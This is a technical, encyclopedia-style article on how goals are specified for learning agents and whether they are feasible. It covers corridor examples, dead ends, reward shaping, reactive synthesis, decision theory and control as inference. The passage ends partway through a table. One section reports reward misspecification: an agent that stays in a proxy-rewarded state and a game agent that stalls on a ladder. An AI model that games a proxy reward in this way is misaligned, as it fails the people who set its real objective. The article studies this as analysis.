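# Stated goals and their feasibility in learning systems

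## What a stated goal says and what it leaves out

In artificial intelligence, a goal specification is an explicit statement of what a system should achieve. A designer may write it as a condition of the world to bring about, a score to maximise, or a sentence in plain English. A learning system then works out from experience or data how to act on it. The goal's feasibility, meaning whether the system can achieve it, depends on how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, where it starts, how much time it has, and which actions it can take. Goal specifications usually include little of this information.

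### A corridor of five cells

Five cells in a row are numbered 1 to 5. An agent (any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them) starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step. If it moves against a wall, it stays in place. Its task is to reach cell 5 in four moves, the minimum needed.

In this small world, the state is the cell the agent stands in, and the actions are left and right. A transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In an empty corridor, P(3 | 2, right) is 1. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define the environment as the states, actions and transition probabilities together, and a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial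 Observability and Stochasticity*, uses a similar corridor of five states in a row, where each move can fail. If a move right works with probability p, four of them take the agent from one end to the other with probability p⁴, or about 0.66 when p is 0.9.

A history is the record of states and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. "Always move right" and "toss a coin at each step" are both policies. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as an input, so one system can be used for many goals.

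We can now define a goal exactly, as a function on states or histories. For the corridor, let g(h) be 1 if the history h includes a visit to cell 5 within the first four moves, and 0 otherwise. Richens and colleagues build their goals in the same way, from a set of wanted states and a marker for when the agent must reach them (now, at the next step, or eventually). Such a definition contains no transition probabilities.

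Feasibility needs more. For a goal g, a starting state s and a limit of k steps, it is

F(g, s, k) = the maximum, over all available policies π, of Pr(g | π, s) within k steps.

Researchers who verify probabilistic systems call this the maximal reachability probability. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines reaching a target both within k steps and with no limit on the number of steps.

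Suppose the corridor has three versions. The first is open, the second has a wall between cells 3 and 4, and the third has a door there that is open one time in ten, drawn afresh at each attempt. Let p be the probability that a move right from cell 3 reaches cell 4. We can find the agent's best chance of success by working backwards from the end of the run. With one move left, the agent is certain to succeed from cell 4 and cannot succeed from any earlier cell. With two moves left, its best chance from cell 3 is p. Its best chance is also p from cell 2 with three moves left, and from cell 1 with all four left. The feasibility of the goal is therefore p, which is 1 in the open corridor, 0 with the wall, and 0.1 with the door. Nobody could compute these numbers from the function g alone, because g is the same in all three versions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) singles out goals whose best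 success probability depends on only one transition probability, and the corridor goal is close to this kind when the other moves are certain.

The agent's best chance of success depends partly on the time limit. With k moves, it gets k − 3 attempts at the door, so its best chance is 1 − 0.9^(k−3), which is 0.19 for five moves, 0.52 for ten and 0.90 for twenty-five. With the wall, the chance is 0 however long the run. The word "available" matters too, because a door blocks an agent that cannot turn the handle, just as a wall would.

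Feasibility also differs from how well a given agent does. An agent that tosses a coin at each step reaches cell 5 in the open corridor one time in sixteen, although the goal there has a feasibility of 1. Richens and colleagues account for this in their measure of competence, which requires an agent with failure rate δ to succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. That standard is fair when the best probability is positive, but for a goal behind the wall the best is 0, so an agent that never leaves cell 1 meets the standard even at δ = 0. Their theorems exclude this case by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, which the wall prevents.

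### When the target is out of reach

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 and nothing otherwise. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) proves that the expected total of a reward of this kind equals the probability of reaching the target, so the reward is equivalent to the target-state goal. With the wall blocking cell 5, every policy gets a total reward of 0. Walking right, pacing up and down and standing still are all equally good by this measure, and the goal doesn't specify what to prefer when the target is out of reach. The agent's behavior then depends on its initial settings and on chance events in training.

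The same problem arises with costs instead of rewards. Planners often assign a cost of 1 to each move until the agent reaches the goal, then look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, call a state a dead end if every policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal from it. With the wall in place, cells 1, 2 and 3 are all dead ends, even though the agent can move among them. Every policy therefore has infinite expected cost, so the criterion cannot select one.

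A graded goal, unlike an all-or-nothing one, ranks failures. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a common form, which gives a reward of 1 at the goal and otherwise subtracts the distance remaining when the run ends. In the walled corridor, an agent scores −4 if it finishes in cell 1, −3 in cell 2 and −2 in cell 3, so the best policy is to walk to cell 3 and wait there. This reward contains no more information about the wall than the all-or-nothing reward does, but its ranking determines which failure the agent should prefer.

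Whether stopping in cell 3 is better than staying four cells away depends on what cell 5 holds. Getting closer helps if a patient there needs to hear a voice, but it wastes power if the cell holds a battery charger the agent can't reach. Ranking cells by distance can also mislead an agent that could reach its target by a detour. Trott and colleagues trained agents in a maze with the distance reward, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO, and none reached the goal in any of five runs. The agents kept ending up in a corridor at the top of the maze. With an added reward that pushed them away from such resting places, they found the goal in all five runs. An agent that has stopped in cell 3 may therefore have done as well as possible, or it may have missed a detour.

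One fix is to measure distance by the number of actions needed to reach the goal, as *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) recommends for mazes where a wall stands between the agent and the goal. This helps when the agent can go around the wall. But if the wall blocks every route, the count is infinite from cells 1, 2 and 3, and there is again no second best. The earlier measure could rank these failures only because it ignored the wall. Counting actions also requires knowing the transition probabilities, so the measure no longer describes only what someone wants.

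Some graded hints reward progress at every step but give almost no second best. In potential-based shaping, the designer scores each state with a function Φ, for instance by its closeness to the target, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over an endless run, the discounted hints add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Designers value this because the hints don't change which policy is best. In the wall example, however, this also means that the hints break no ties. Short runs are an exception because the sum also includes a remainder that depends on where the agent finishes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) puts the factor multiplying this remainder at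 about 0.04 after the 324 steps of its navigation task. After four moves with the same discount, the factor would be 0.96, and cell 3 would be ahead again. The paper also notes that PPO learns from single steps and short sums, so hints can steer training even where they barely change the ranking of whole policies.

Kolobov and colleagues handle failure more directly, by assigning it a penalty D. If the agent simply incurs D on entering a dead end, a state with a slim chance of success can have a higher expected cost than a hopeless one. They therefore let the agent accept the penalty and stop wherever the expected cost of going on is D or more. In the corridor with the door, with a cost of one unit per move and no time limit, the agent needs 13 moves on average: two to reach cell 3, ten attempts at the door and one last move. It therefore sets out if D is 20 but gives up in cell 1 if D is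 12. Behind the wall, it gives up at once whatever the value of D. This method suits cases where failure has a known price, such as missing a concert after buying a ticket. For an ascent of Everest, where failure may mean death, they propose maximising the probability of success first and comparing costs only among policies that tie on it.

A designer who wants an agent to avoid a wall can get at least three behaviours from the same wish: the agent may do anything at all, walk to cell 3, or stop immediately.

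### The forms a goal can take

Designers give goals to learning systems in five main forms. Here is the corridor goal in each of them.

| Form | The corridor goal in that form | Order among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | Be in cell 5 within four moves | None |
| Reward function | 1 for reaching cell 5, 0 otherwise; or minus the distance left | None in the first version; nearer is better in the second |
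| Target return (a total reward that the user requests) | Obtain a total of 1 | None in the request itself |
| Prior preference (a probability distribution that makes wanted outcomes likely in the agent's own model) | Cell 5 with probability 0.96, every other cell with 0.01 | Only if the leftover probability is uneven |
| Written instruction | "Go to the last cell" | Whatever the reader infers |

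The fourth form makes a goal hardest to distinguish from a world model, because both are the same type of object. The essay *On Goal-Models* similarly describes a goal as a model of how one wants the world to be. The fifth form has the most room for a fallback, because a sentence can include one. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. An optimal robot takes whichever course is more likely to work.

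An "or" of this kind doesn't specify which outcome the designer prefers. Suppose cell 1 has a button that calls for help and ends the run, and the goal becomes "reach cell 5 or press the button". The new goal has a feasibility of 1 in all three corridors. But in the open corridor, pressing the button satisfies it just as fully as walking to cell 5, so the agent has no reason to walk. To express "cell 5 if possible, otherwise call", the designer has to assign unequal values, say 1 for cell 5 and 0.3 for the call. The agent then walks if its chance of arrival is above 0.3, so it walks in the open corridor and calls in the other two. To apply this rule, it needs an estimate of that chance, which has to come from a world model.

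### Bad goals and infeasible goals

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and it did, including his food and his daughter. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses the story to introduce rewards that misstate what a person wants. Midas's wish was feasible, but he didn't want the result. A person who sends an agent to cell 5 behind a wall has the opposite problem, because they want the agent to arrive and it can't. Adding a door to the wall, or using an agent that can climb, would make the corridor goal feasible, whereas greater powers would only have harmed Midas sooner.

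Van Roy's notes also contain a picture that distinguishes bad goals from infeasible ones. Over a long run, each policy spends some fraction of its time in each state. The fractions that policies can achieve form a region whose shape depends only on the transition probabilities. The reward function is an arrow, and the best policy is at the point of the region farthest in that direction. A goal is bad if its arrow points the wrong way and infeasible if it requires a point outside the region.

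One fault can lead to the other, however. A designer who expects trouble at cell 4 might add a small reward for every step spent in cell 3. If the corridor turns out to be open, the agent may stay in cell 3 to keep collecting that reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse a three-state example of this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent must pass through a middle state, where the true reward is −1, to reach a final state with a large reward M, after which it returns to a starting state that takes a long time to leave. If the agent is given even M/20 for being in the middle state, the best policy under that reward is to stay there for good, provided M is large and the return is slow enough. The agent then averages −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. The theorem covers only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general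 version to later work. Van Roy does report a similar-looking case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a reward learned from human choices climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and stalled on the top rung.

### Beliefs, desires and the shopping list

Philosophers draw a similar line between what a person believes and what a person wants. In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he has to change the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, he has to change the list. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on the book, also titled *Intention*, notes that this contrast is now called "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs should fit the world and the world is to be made to fit desires. Kissine (2007)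 reports John Searle's version, in which the world is at fault when a desire is unmet and the believer is at fault when a belief is false. In the corridor, a bump against the wall is a reason to revise the world model's entry for P(4 | 3, right), but it doesn't show that cell 5 was the wrong goal. The shopping metaphor doesn't help with goals that can't be reached, such as buying an item that no shop sells. Frost (2012) argues in a dissertation that direction of fit is "a hopeless idea" because it rests on misguided intuitions of symmetry between the two kinds of state. The separation of g from P doesn't depend on that symmetry, since it needs only the two definitions.

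In practice, an observer sees choices that reflect both a person's goals and their beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and must choose between two short stretches of movement on a grid. The first ends at the left edge, away from the treasure, and carries a penalty of one unit. The second makes progress towards the treasure and carries a penalty of two. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end picks the second. A person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, picks the first. Both want only the treasure, but a system that knows the left edge is a dead end, and assumes the person knows it too, would conclude from the first choice that something valuable lies on the left.

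## Formal results on separating goals from beliefs

The corridor shows that a goal can be feasible in one environment and infeasible in another. Computer scientists have proved a stronger version of this claim in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a logical description of what they should do. According to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), the logician Alonzo Church asked in 1963 how to find a circuit whose behavior always satisfies a given formula relating its inputs to its outputs. Rabin solved the problem in 1969, as did Büchi and Landweber. More recent work mostly uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words for time, such as "always", "next" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. The classic paper on the LTL version is Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989).

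### Satisfiable and realizable specifications

In these problems, the environment sets some of the variables (the inputs) and the system sets the rest (the outputs). A specification is satisfiable if at least one history of inputs and outputs meets it. It is realizable if some system can guarantee it whatever the environment does. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) states this exactly. A strategy σ takes the inputs received so far and returns the current output. The specification is realizable if there is a σ for which every infinite input sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … leads to a history

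(x₀, σ(x₀)), (x₁, σ(x₀x₁)), (x₂, σ(x₀x₁x₂)), …

that meets it. The strategy never has access to an input that hasn't arrived yet.

Pnueli's lecture slides *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) give an example that "requires clairvoyance", in which a controller must signal at one step exactly when a request will arrive at the next. Let g be 1 at a step with a signal and r be 1 at a step with a request, so the rule is g(t) = r(t+1) for every step t. For example, a history with requests at steps 2 and 5 and signals at steps 1 and 4 satisfies the rule. Shifting any sequence of requests one step earlier gives the matching sequence of signals.

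No controller can guarantee the rule, however. It has to make its first choice, g(1), before r(2) exists, and the environment can then set r(2) to the opposite value.

If the roles are swapped, so that the environment sends the signals and the system makes the requests, the formula stays exactly the same, but a system with one bit of memory can guarantee it by making a request whenever it saw a signal one step earlier. The formula alone therefore does not determine whether it is realizable.

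Realizability is stricter than the feasibility defined for the corridor, which was a probability in one known environment. If a fair coin decided each request, any controller would get n steps right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If requests arrived one time in ten, a controller that never signalled would get ten steps right with probability 0.35. Both controllers could succeed, but neither is guaranteed to. Even a goal that an agent would reach with probability 1 can be unrealizable. In the corridor with the door that opens one time in ten, an agent with no time limit reaches cell 5 with probability 1, but if the environment controlled the door, it could keep it shut forever, and the same goal would be unrealizable. An "unrealizable" verdict can therefore be too pessimistic where nobody is working against the system.

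Pnueli and Rosner were strict because earlier attempts to synthesise programs from temporal logic had checked only satisfiability. Pnueli notes that such solutions are acceptable only when the environment cooperates fully, and he credits Rosner with demanding, in 1988, that a system also meet its specification in adversarial environments.

### What a realizability check needs and costs

The check requires the specification, who sets each variable, and the order of moves. Usually the system sees the current input before it chooses its output, but *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) tests what happens when some outputs have to come first. For example, a robot must know whether it senses a person before it can decide whether to turn on its camera, but it can choose where to move without that information. In the clairvoyance example, letting the system choose one step later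 would make the rule realizable.

The check may also need assumptions about how the environment behaves. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes a system that must eventually grant every request, but must not grant in the step after a "cancel" input or another grant. A system could meet the first requirement alone by granting at every step, or the second alone by never granting. Together they are unrealizable, because the environment can send "cancel" at every step. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives a similar case, in which an arbiter shares a resource between two processes and the environment can withhold access forever.

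Assuming that "cancel" never arrives makes the first specification realizable. But a system built on this assumption would ignore "cancel", so it guarantees nothing if someone does cancel. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* prefers a milder assumption, that the environment will eventually stop cancelling if a request has not been granted. In both cases the designer has added a claim about the world to the formula. A specification of the form "if the environment behaves like this, then achieve that" combines a goal with a belief, and only a reader who knows which clause is which can separate them.

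Pnueli and Rosner proved that realizability for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula. To illustrate roughly, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about four billion, and 2 to the power 2⁶ is about eighteen billion billion. Satisfiability for LTL is easier, since it needs only polynomial memory. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) points to a restricted fragment called GR(1), which has an efficient polynomial-time algorithm and has been used in robotics. When variables range over infinite domains, the problem is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) nevertheless settled most of its test models with an approximate method. So a designer can have a complete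 goal and know exactly what the environment may do, but still lack the computing power to find out whether any system can succeed.

### Two agents that agree on every bet

Synthesis keeps the goal and the environment apart because the designer supplies them separately. Decision theory tries to recover the same division from an agent's preferences. Its standard formula for the expected utility of a bet is

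EU = Σ P(s) · u(s, x(s)),

where P(s) is the probability of state s, x(s) is what the bet pays in that state, and u(s, x) is the value of that payment there. Beliefs go into P and desires into u. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that preferences obeying certain axioms determine a unique P, along with a utility function that is unique up to its scale and zero point. The uniqueness depends on assuming that a prize has the same value in every state.

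Two agents with different beliefs and values can rank every bet alike, because their choices fix only the products of probability and value. Suppose one agent gives wet and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each, and values a unit of money at 2 when it is wet and 1 when it is dry. A second agent gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and values money at 1.5 in both. For a bet that pays x if wet and y if dry, the first agent's expected utility is ½·2x + ½·y, and the second's is ⅔·1.5x + ⅓·1.5y. Both equal x + y/2, so the agents rank every bet alike. Any positive probabilities would fit these choices with suitable values. For example, an agent that is 99% sure of rain would bet in the same way if it valued money at about 1.01 when wet and 50 when dry.

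Savage's assumption leads to the second description for both agents, so it gets the first agent's belief wrong. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann objected with the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man might prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss with the same payoff, even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because money would mean little to him without her.

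Paying the agents for accurate forecasts doesn't help separate their goals from their beliefs. Proper scoring rules are payment schemes that give a forecaster the highest expected payment for reporting their true probability. Under any of these rules, the second agent reports a 2/3 chance of rain, but so does the first, because money is worth twice as much to it when it rains.

The same ambiguity affects what an observer can learn about feasibility. If an agent refuses to spend anything on a prize that it can collect only in cell 5, it may believe that it cannot reach cell 5, or it may have no use for the prize there.

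An observer can tell the two weather agents apart by their choices if the agents can affect the weather. If each has 100 units of money and can buy a device that makes rain certain, the first agent would pay up to 25 units for it, because the device raises the expected value of its money from 150 to 200. The second would pay nothing, because its money is worth 150 in either weather. Jacques Drèze, another economist, developed a theory of such choices, in which agents influence which state occurs. The observer still has to assume that both agents trust the device and that having no money is equally bad in rain and in dry weather.

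### The Jeffrey–Bolker result

Savage's framework needs a line between states, which the agent has beliefs about, and prizes, which it values. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removes it. Every proposition has both a probability P and a desirability V, including propositions about the agent's own acts. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is their average, weighted by probability:

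V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

This theory does not need prizes with a fixed value, but it does not usually determine probabilities and desirabilities uniquely either. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences among propositions usually fit a whole family of pairs (P, V). Suppose wet and dry weather each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + V/3 and dividing its desirability by the same factor gives wet weather a probability of 2/3 and a desirability of 3/4, and dry weather a probability of 1/3 and a desirability of −3/2. The order of preference is unchanged because the new desirability, V/(1 + V/3), rises whenever V does, provided that no proposition has a desirability of −3 or below. The averaging rule also still holds, because the products P·V are unchanged and the new probabilities still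 add up correctly.

An observer has less freedom here than in the bets on the weather, where they could rescale each state by any positive factor. Here the factor must be a linear function of desirability. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, every such factor except a constant would make some probability negative, so P is unique in that case.

The main reply to the non-uniqueness is to use evidence beyond preferences. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, and shows that suitable axioms on the two rankings together fix a unique probability. In the example, the agent only has to say whether rain is more likely than dry weather. If it answers "equally likely", the second pair is wrong. This works only for an agent that can make such judgements, and it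 abandons the goal of inferring beliefs from choices alone.

### Lewis on desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis argued against the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. On this view, wanting to reach cell 5 is just believing that reaching it would be good, which may seem plausible if choices don't always separate beliefs from desires. Lewis took the view to mean that for each proposition A there is another, A° ("A is good"), whose probability always equals the desirability of A, so V(A) = P(A°).

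A simplified version of his argument uses four possibilities. Let A be "the agent reaches cell 5", and suppose A and A° are independent, each with probability 1/2. The four combinations of true and false then have probability 1/4 each. If V(A) is also 1/2, the equation holds. The agent now learns that at least one of A and A° is true. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves three cases with probability 1/3 each. A° is true in two of them, so P(A°) rises to 2/3.

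The desirability of A is an average over the cases where A is true, weighted by how likely each is given A. The new information ruled out none of those cases and did not change their relative weights, so V(A) is still 1/2. The equation now fails, even though the agent only learned a fact and updated its probabilities in the standard way. Except in trivial cases, no choice of A° makes the equation hold through all such changes of belief.

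Huw Price replied in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) that the view should use a conditional probability, so that V(A) = P(A°|A). In the example, this is 1/2 before and after the agent learns the new fact, so the argument no longer works. The repair has a drawback, which is easiest to see when the same proposition G, "things are good", serves as A° for every A. P(G|A) is then an ordinary expected utility, with a value of 1 where G is true and 0 elsewhere, so the desire remains in the choice of which situations count as good.

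Lewis's argument is about a strict identity that must hold under every change of belief. An engineer can still write a goal as a probability distribution and label it as a goal, as designers do in active inference.

### Separation by design and separation from behaviour

A planning program for the corridor can store the goal function g and the transition probabilities P in different places. The designer builds in this separation, so nobody has to infer it.

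A policy stored as a list of actions doesn't separate goals from beliefs. An agent that stays in cell 1 may have a model that includes a wall, a goal of staying put, or no goal at all. Systems that infer a person's goals from their behaviour have the same difficulty, as the treasure example showed.

A result in control theory separates estimating a system's state from deciding what to do, but this only partly separates beliefs from goals. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the best controller has two parts. One estimates the present state from noisy measurements, and the other multiplies that estimate by a fixed matrix to get the action. This division follows from the mathematics of the best solution and doesn't have to be assumed. Engineers can design the estimator without knowing the costs, but the matrix depends on both the costs and how the system responds to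 actions. Both parts depend on facts about what actions can achieve, so a change in the dynamics changes both. The result also describes one way to build an optimal controller, and it doesn't imply that a network trained from start to finish will have two such parts.

### Recovering a world model from choices among goals

In work first published as *General agents need world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who already knows an agent's goals can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must observe the state fully, follow a deterministic policy, and meet the competence standard described earlier, with failure rate δ, on every goal made of up to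 n successive sub-goals. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was trained, how it works inside, or whether its preferences obey Savage's axioms.

The method offers the agent a choice between two sub-goals that cannot both succeed. Return to the door between cells 3 and 4, which opens one time in ten, and let the agent come back freely after passing through. The agent must make ten attempts at the door, and it succeeds if either

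- at most r of the attempts get through, or
- more than r of them do.

Each option requires a different first action, so an observer can tell which one the agent is pursuing without watching it try the door. With r = 0, the second option is better, because the chance of getting through at least once is 0.65. With r = 1, the first is better, because the chance of getting through at most once is 0.74. An optimal agent therefore switches as r goes from 0 to 1, which it would do only if the door's probability were between about 0.067 and 0.162. With a hundred attempts, the agent switches at r = 10, which narrows the range to between about 0.096 and 0.106.

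An imperfect agent can sometimes choose the worse option, but the competence standard limits how often. At r = 0, the worse option has only 54% of the better one's chance of success, so an agent with δ below 0.46 may not choose it. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.045. They also prove that the method fails completely for agents that are optimal only at goals about the next step, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

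They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on different amounts of experience gathered by acting at random. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version that needs only good average performance and also covers agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes also allows for random choices, provided δ is below 1/2, and shows that agents that randomise must still learn their environment.

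The theorem avoids the problem of the two weather agents by taking the goal as known and equating its value with success. Richens and colleagues contrast their approach with Savage's, which they note may assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their approach recovers the true dynamics because an agent could not reach the required competence unless its policy reflected them. But an agent that also had a strong aversion to cell 3 would fall short of that competence, and the theorem would not apply. The result does not show how to separate an unknown goal from unknown beliefs.

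### What the theorem implies about feasibility

An observer who has recovered all the transition probabilities can work out the feasibility of any goal, using the same backward calculation as in the corridor. A sufficiently competent agent's policy therefore contains the information needed to tell feasible goals from infeasible ones, but this doesn't show whether the agent uses that information. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the policy, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

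The information may also be too coarse. Small errors grow over several steps. In the corridor where each move works with probability 0.9, an error of 0.045 in that probability means the estimated chance of crossing could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.80, when the true chance is 0.66. The problem is worse for rare events. For a door that opens one time in a thousand, the error bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The theorem would therefore allow the recovered model of such an agent to show a wall in place of the door. That error hardly matters for a single attempt, but over ten thousand attempts the door is almost certain to open.

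An infeasible goal on its own puts no constraint on the agent, as the walled corridor showed. Nayebi excludes such goals because the paper's measure of regret divides by the best achievable probability. An either-or goal can still constrain the agent when one of its options is infeasible. From cell 1, "be in cell 5 at the next step" has probability 0 even in an open corridor. If the goal becomes "be in cell 5 at the next step, or press the button now", the best probability is 1, and an agent that ignored the button would violate the standard for any δ below 1. Competence at either-or goals therefore includes leaving an infeasible option for a feasible one. The theorem has no separate test of whether an agent can report that a goal is impossible.

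### Agents with limited computation

These results assume that an agent can keep the same world model when its goal changes. A common objection is that this assumption fails when memory and computing time are limited. For example, an agent with room for only one transition probability should store the one for the door if its goal is cell 5, but the one for a move between cells 1 and 2 if its goal is to move between those cells. The corridor is the same in both cases, but what the agent represents depends on its goal, so a model stored for one goal can't be relied on for another.

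*World Models in Pieces* supports the objection with a proof that if an agent is suboptimal and decides deterministically from the current state and goal alone, no bound δ below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length. The paper therefore certifies an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the door, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, its error bound is about 0.017. However, the certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it is better suited to an evaluator who already knows the environment than to one who hopes to learn about it from the agent.

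Such a model is most likely to have gaps where the agent's goals have never tested it. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent tells apart situations its goals never require it to distinguish. An agent trained only on errands in cells 1 to 3 could be excellent at all of them and have no information about the door. If someone then sends it to cell 5, its past competence is no evidence that it can judge whether the trip is possible.

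The objection counts against the assumption that a trained agent has a goal in one part and a complete, reusable model in another. It doesn't affect the definitions of a goal and a transition probability, which are different functions however small the agent is.

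## Goals written into the agent's predictive model

Two families of methods put the goal and the transition probabilities into a single probabilistic model, whereas a planning program can store them separately. They work out the agent's actions with the calculations that statisticians use to infer hidden facts from data, so designers can use many existing inference algorithms. The danger is that these calculations treat the goal as evidence, so the goal can change the agent's beliefs about the world.

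Control as inference and active inference both start from a model that predicts what follows from each action. These predictions alone don't determine which action is better, so the designer has to add the goal. In control as inference, the designer adds a variable that marks success and leaves the model of the environment unchanged. In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, the designer biases the model's predictions so that the outcomes the agent should seek are predicted as likely.

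### A variable that marks success

The standard account of control as inference is by Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Each time step t has an optimality variable Oₜ, which is 1 if the step counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't. Its probability depends on the reward r:

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A reward of 0 makes success certain, and a reward of −2 gives it a probability of 0.135. The designer then sets every Oₜ to 1, as though someone had watched the whole run succeed, and asks which actions probably led there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a run given success is proportional to

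(probability of the run under the environment's dynamics) × exp(total reward).

A positive reward r would make exp(r) greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Levine fixes this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, which leaves an equivalent problem. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) also notes that exp(r) can exceed 1, but calls this harmless for the inference.

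The method works well when each action always has the same result. All possible runs from a given start then have the same first factor, so the run with the highest reward is the most probable, and a run's probability falls exponentially as its reward decreases. A run through the corridor's wall has probability 0 whatever its reward. Conditioning on success therefore can't make the model predict an impossible event, but it can make the model overestimate the chance of an unlikely one.

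### How success distorts the odds of a gamble

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of −2, or a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.2 and −3 otherwise. The gamble's mean reward is −2.4, so an agent that maximises mean reward plays safe. The probabilities of success are

- safe action: exp(−2) = 0.135
- gamble: 0.2 × exp(0) + 0.8 × exp(−3) = 0.240.

If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 0.64. Given the gamble, conditioning on success also raises the model's forecast of winning from the true chance of 0.2 to 0.2/0.240, or 0.83.

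Levine explains the distortion as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics if it accepts a penalty. In the example, the agent acts as if it could raise the probability of winning from 0.2 to 0.83. This raises the gamble's mean reward to −0.50. Subtracting the penalty of 0.93 for departing from the true probability gives −1.43, which is better than the safe action's −2. No real agent can change the probability this way, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can have disastrous results.

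The scale of the rewards matters too. Multiplying all of them by ten leaves the order of the mean rewards unchanged, but the probabilities of success become about 0.2 for the gamble and two in a billion for the safe action. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.4 gives the safe action the higher probability. A designer who treats the reward as a score in arbitrary units would not expect either change to matter.

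Continuous rewards have a similar problem. If a reward r follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithm of the average of exp(r) is μ + σ²/2, so uncertainty counts as reward. *Not all uncertainty is alike* derives an agent with the exponential rule for a task whose rewards drift over time. That agent did substantially worse than a policy that never explores, and the gap was widest where drift renewed the uncertainty fastest, as expected from the formula. The paper's own method uses an S-shaped function of reward, which stays below 1.

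### Holding the dynamics fixed

The standard repair lets the inference change the agent's policy and nothing else. Levine fixes the starting state and the transition probabilities at their true values, then looks for the policy whose runs come closest to the distribution given success. This is equivalent to maximising

expected total reward + entropy of the policy,

where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. When looking ahead, the agent now averages over the possible next states instead of giving extra weight to the lucky ones. The safe action scores −2 and the gamble −2.4, and the chance of winning stays at 0.2.

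The repaired policy still gambles 40% of the time, because the entropy term rewards variety in the agent's choices. Multiplying the rewards by ten reduces that rate to about 2%. Before the repair, the same multiplication made the agent almost certain to gamble.

The repair stops the goal from changing the agent's estimate of the odds, but it doesn't make that estimate accurate. If the agent has learned from poor data that the gamble wins half the time, holding the dynamics fixed preserves that mistake.

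### The number that conditioning divides out

Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of success so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. This overall probability also measures feasibility. Suppose a run in the corridor earns 0 if the agent reaches cell 5 within four moves and −10 if it doesn't. Even a failed run then counts as a success with probability exp(−10), or about 0.000045. Before conditioning, the agent moves left or right with equal probability.

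| Corridor | Overall probability of success | Probability of four moves right, given success | Best achievable chance of reaching cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.063 | 0.999 | 1 |
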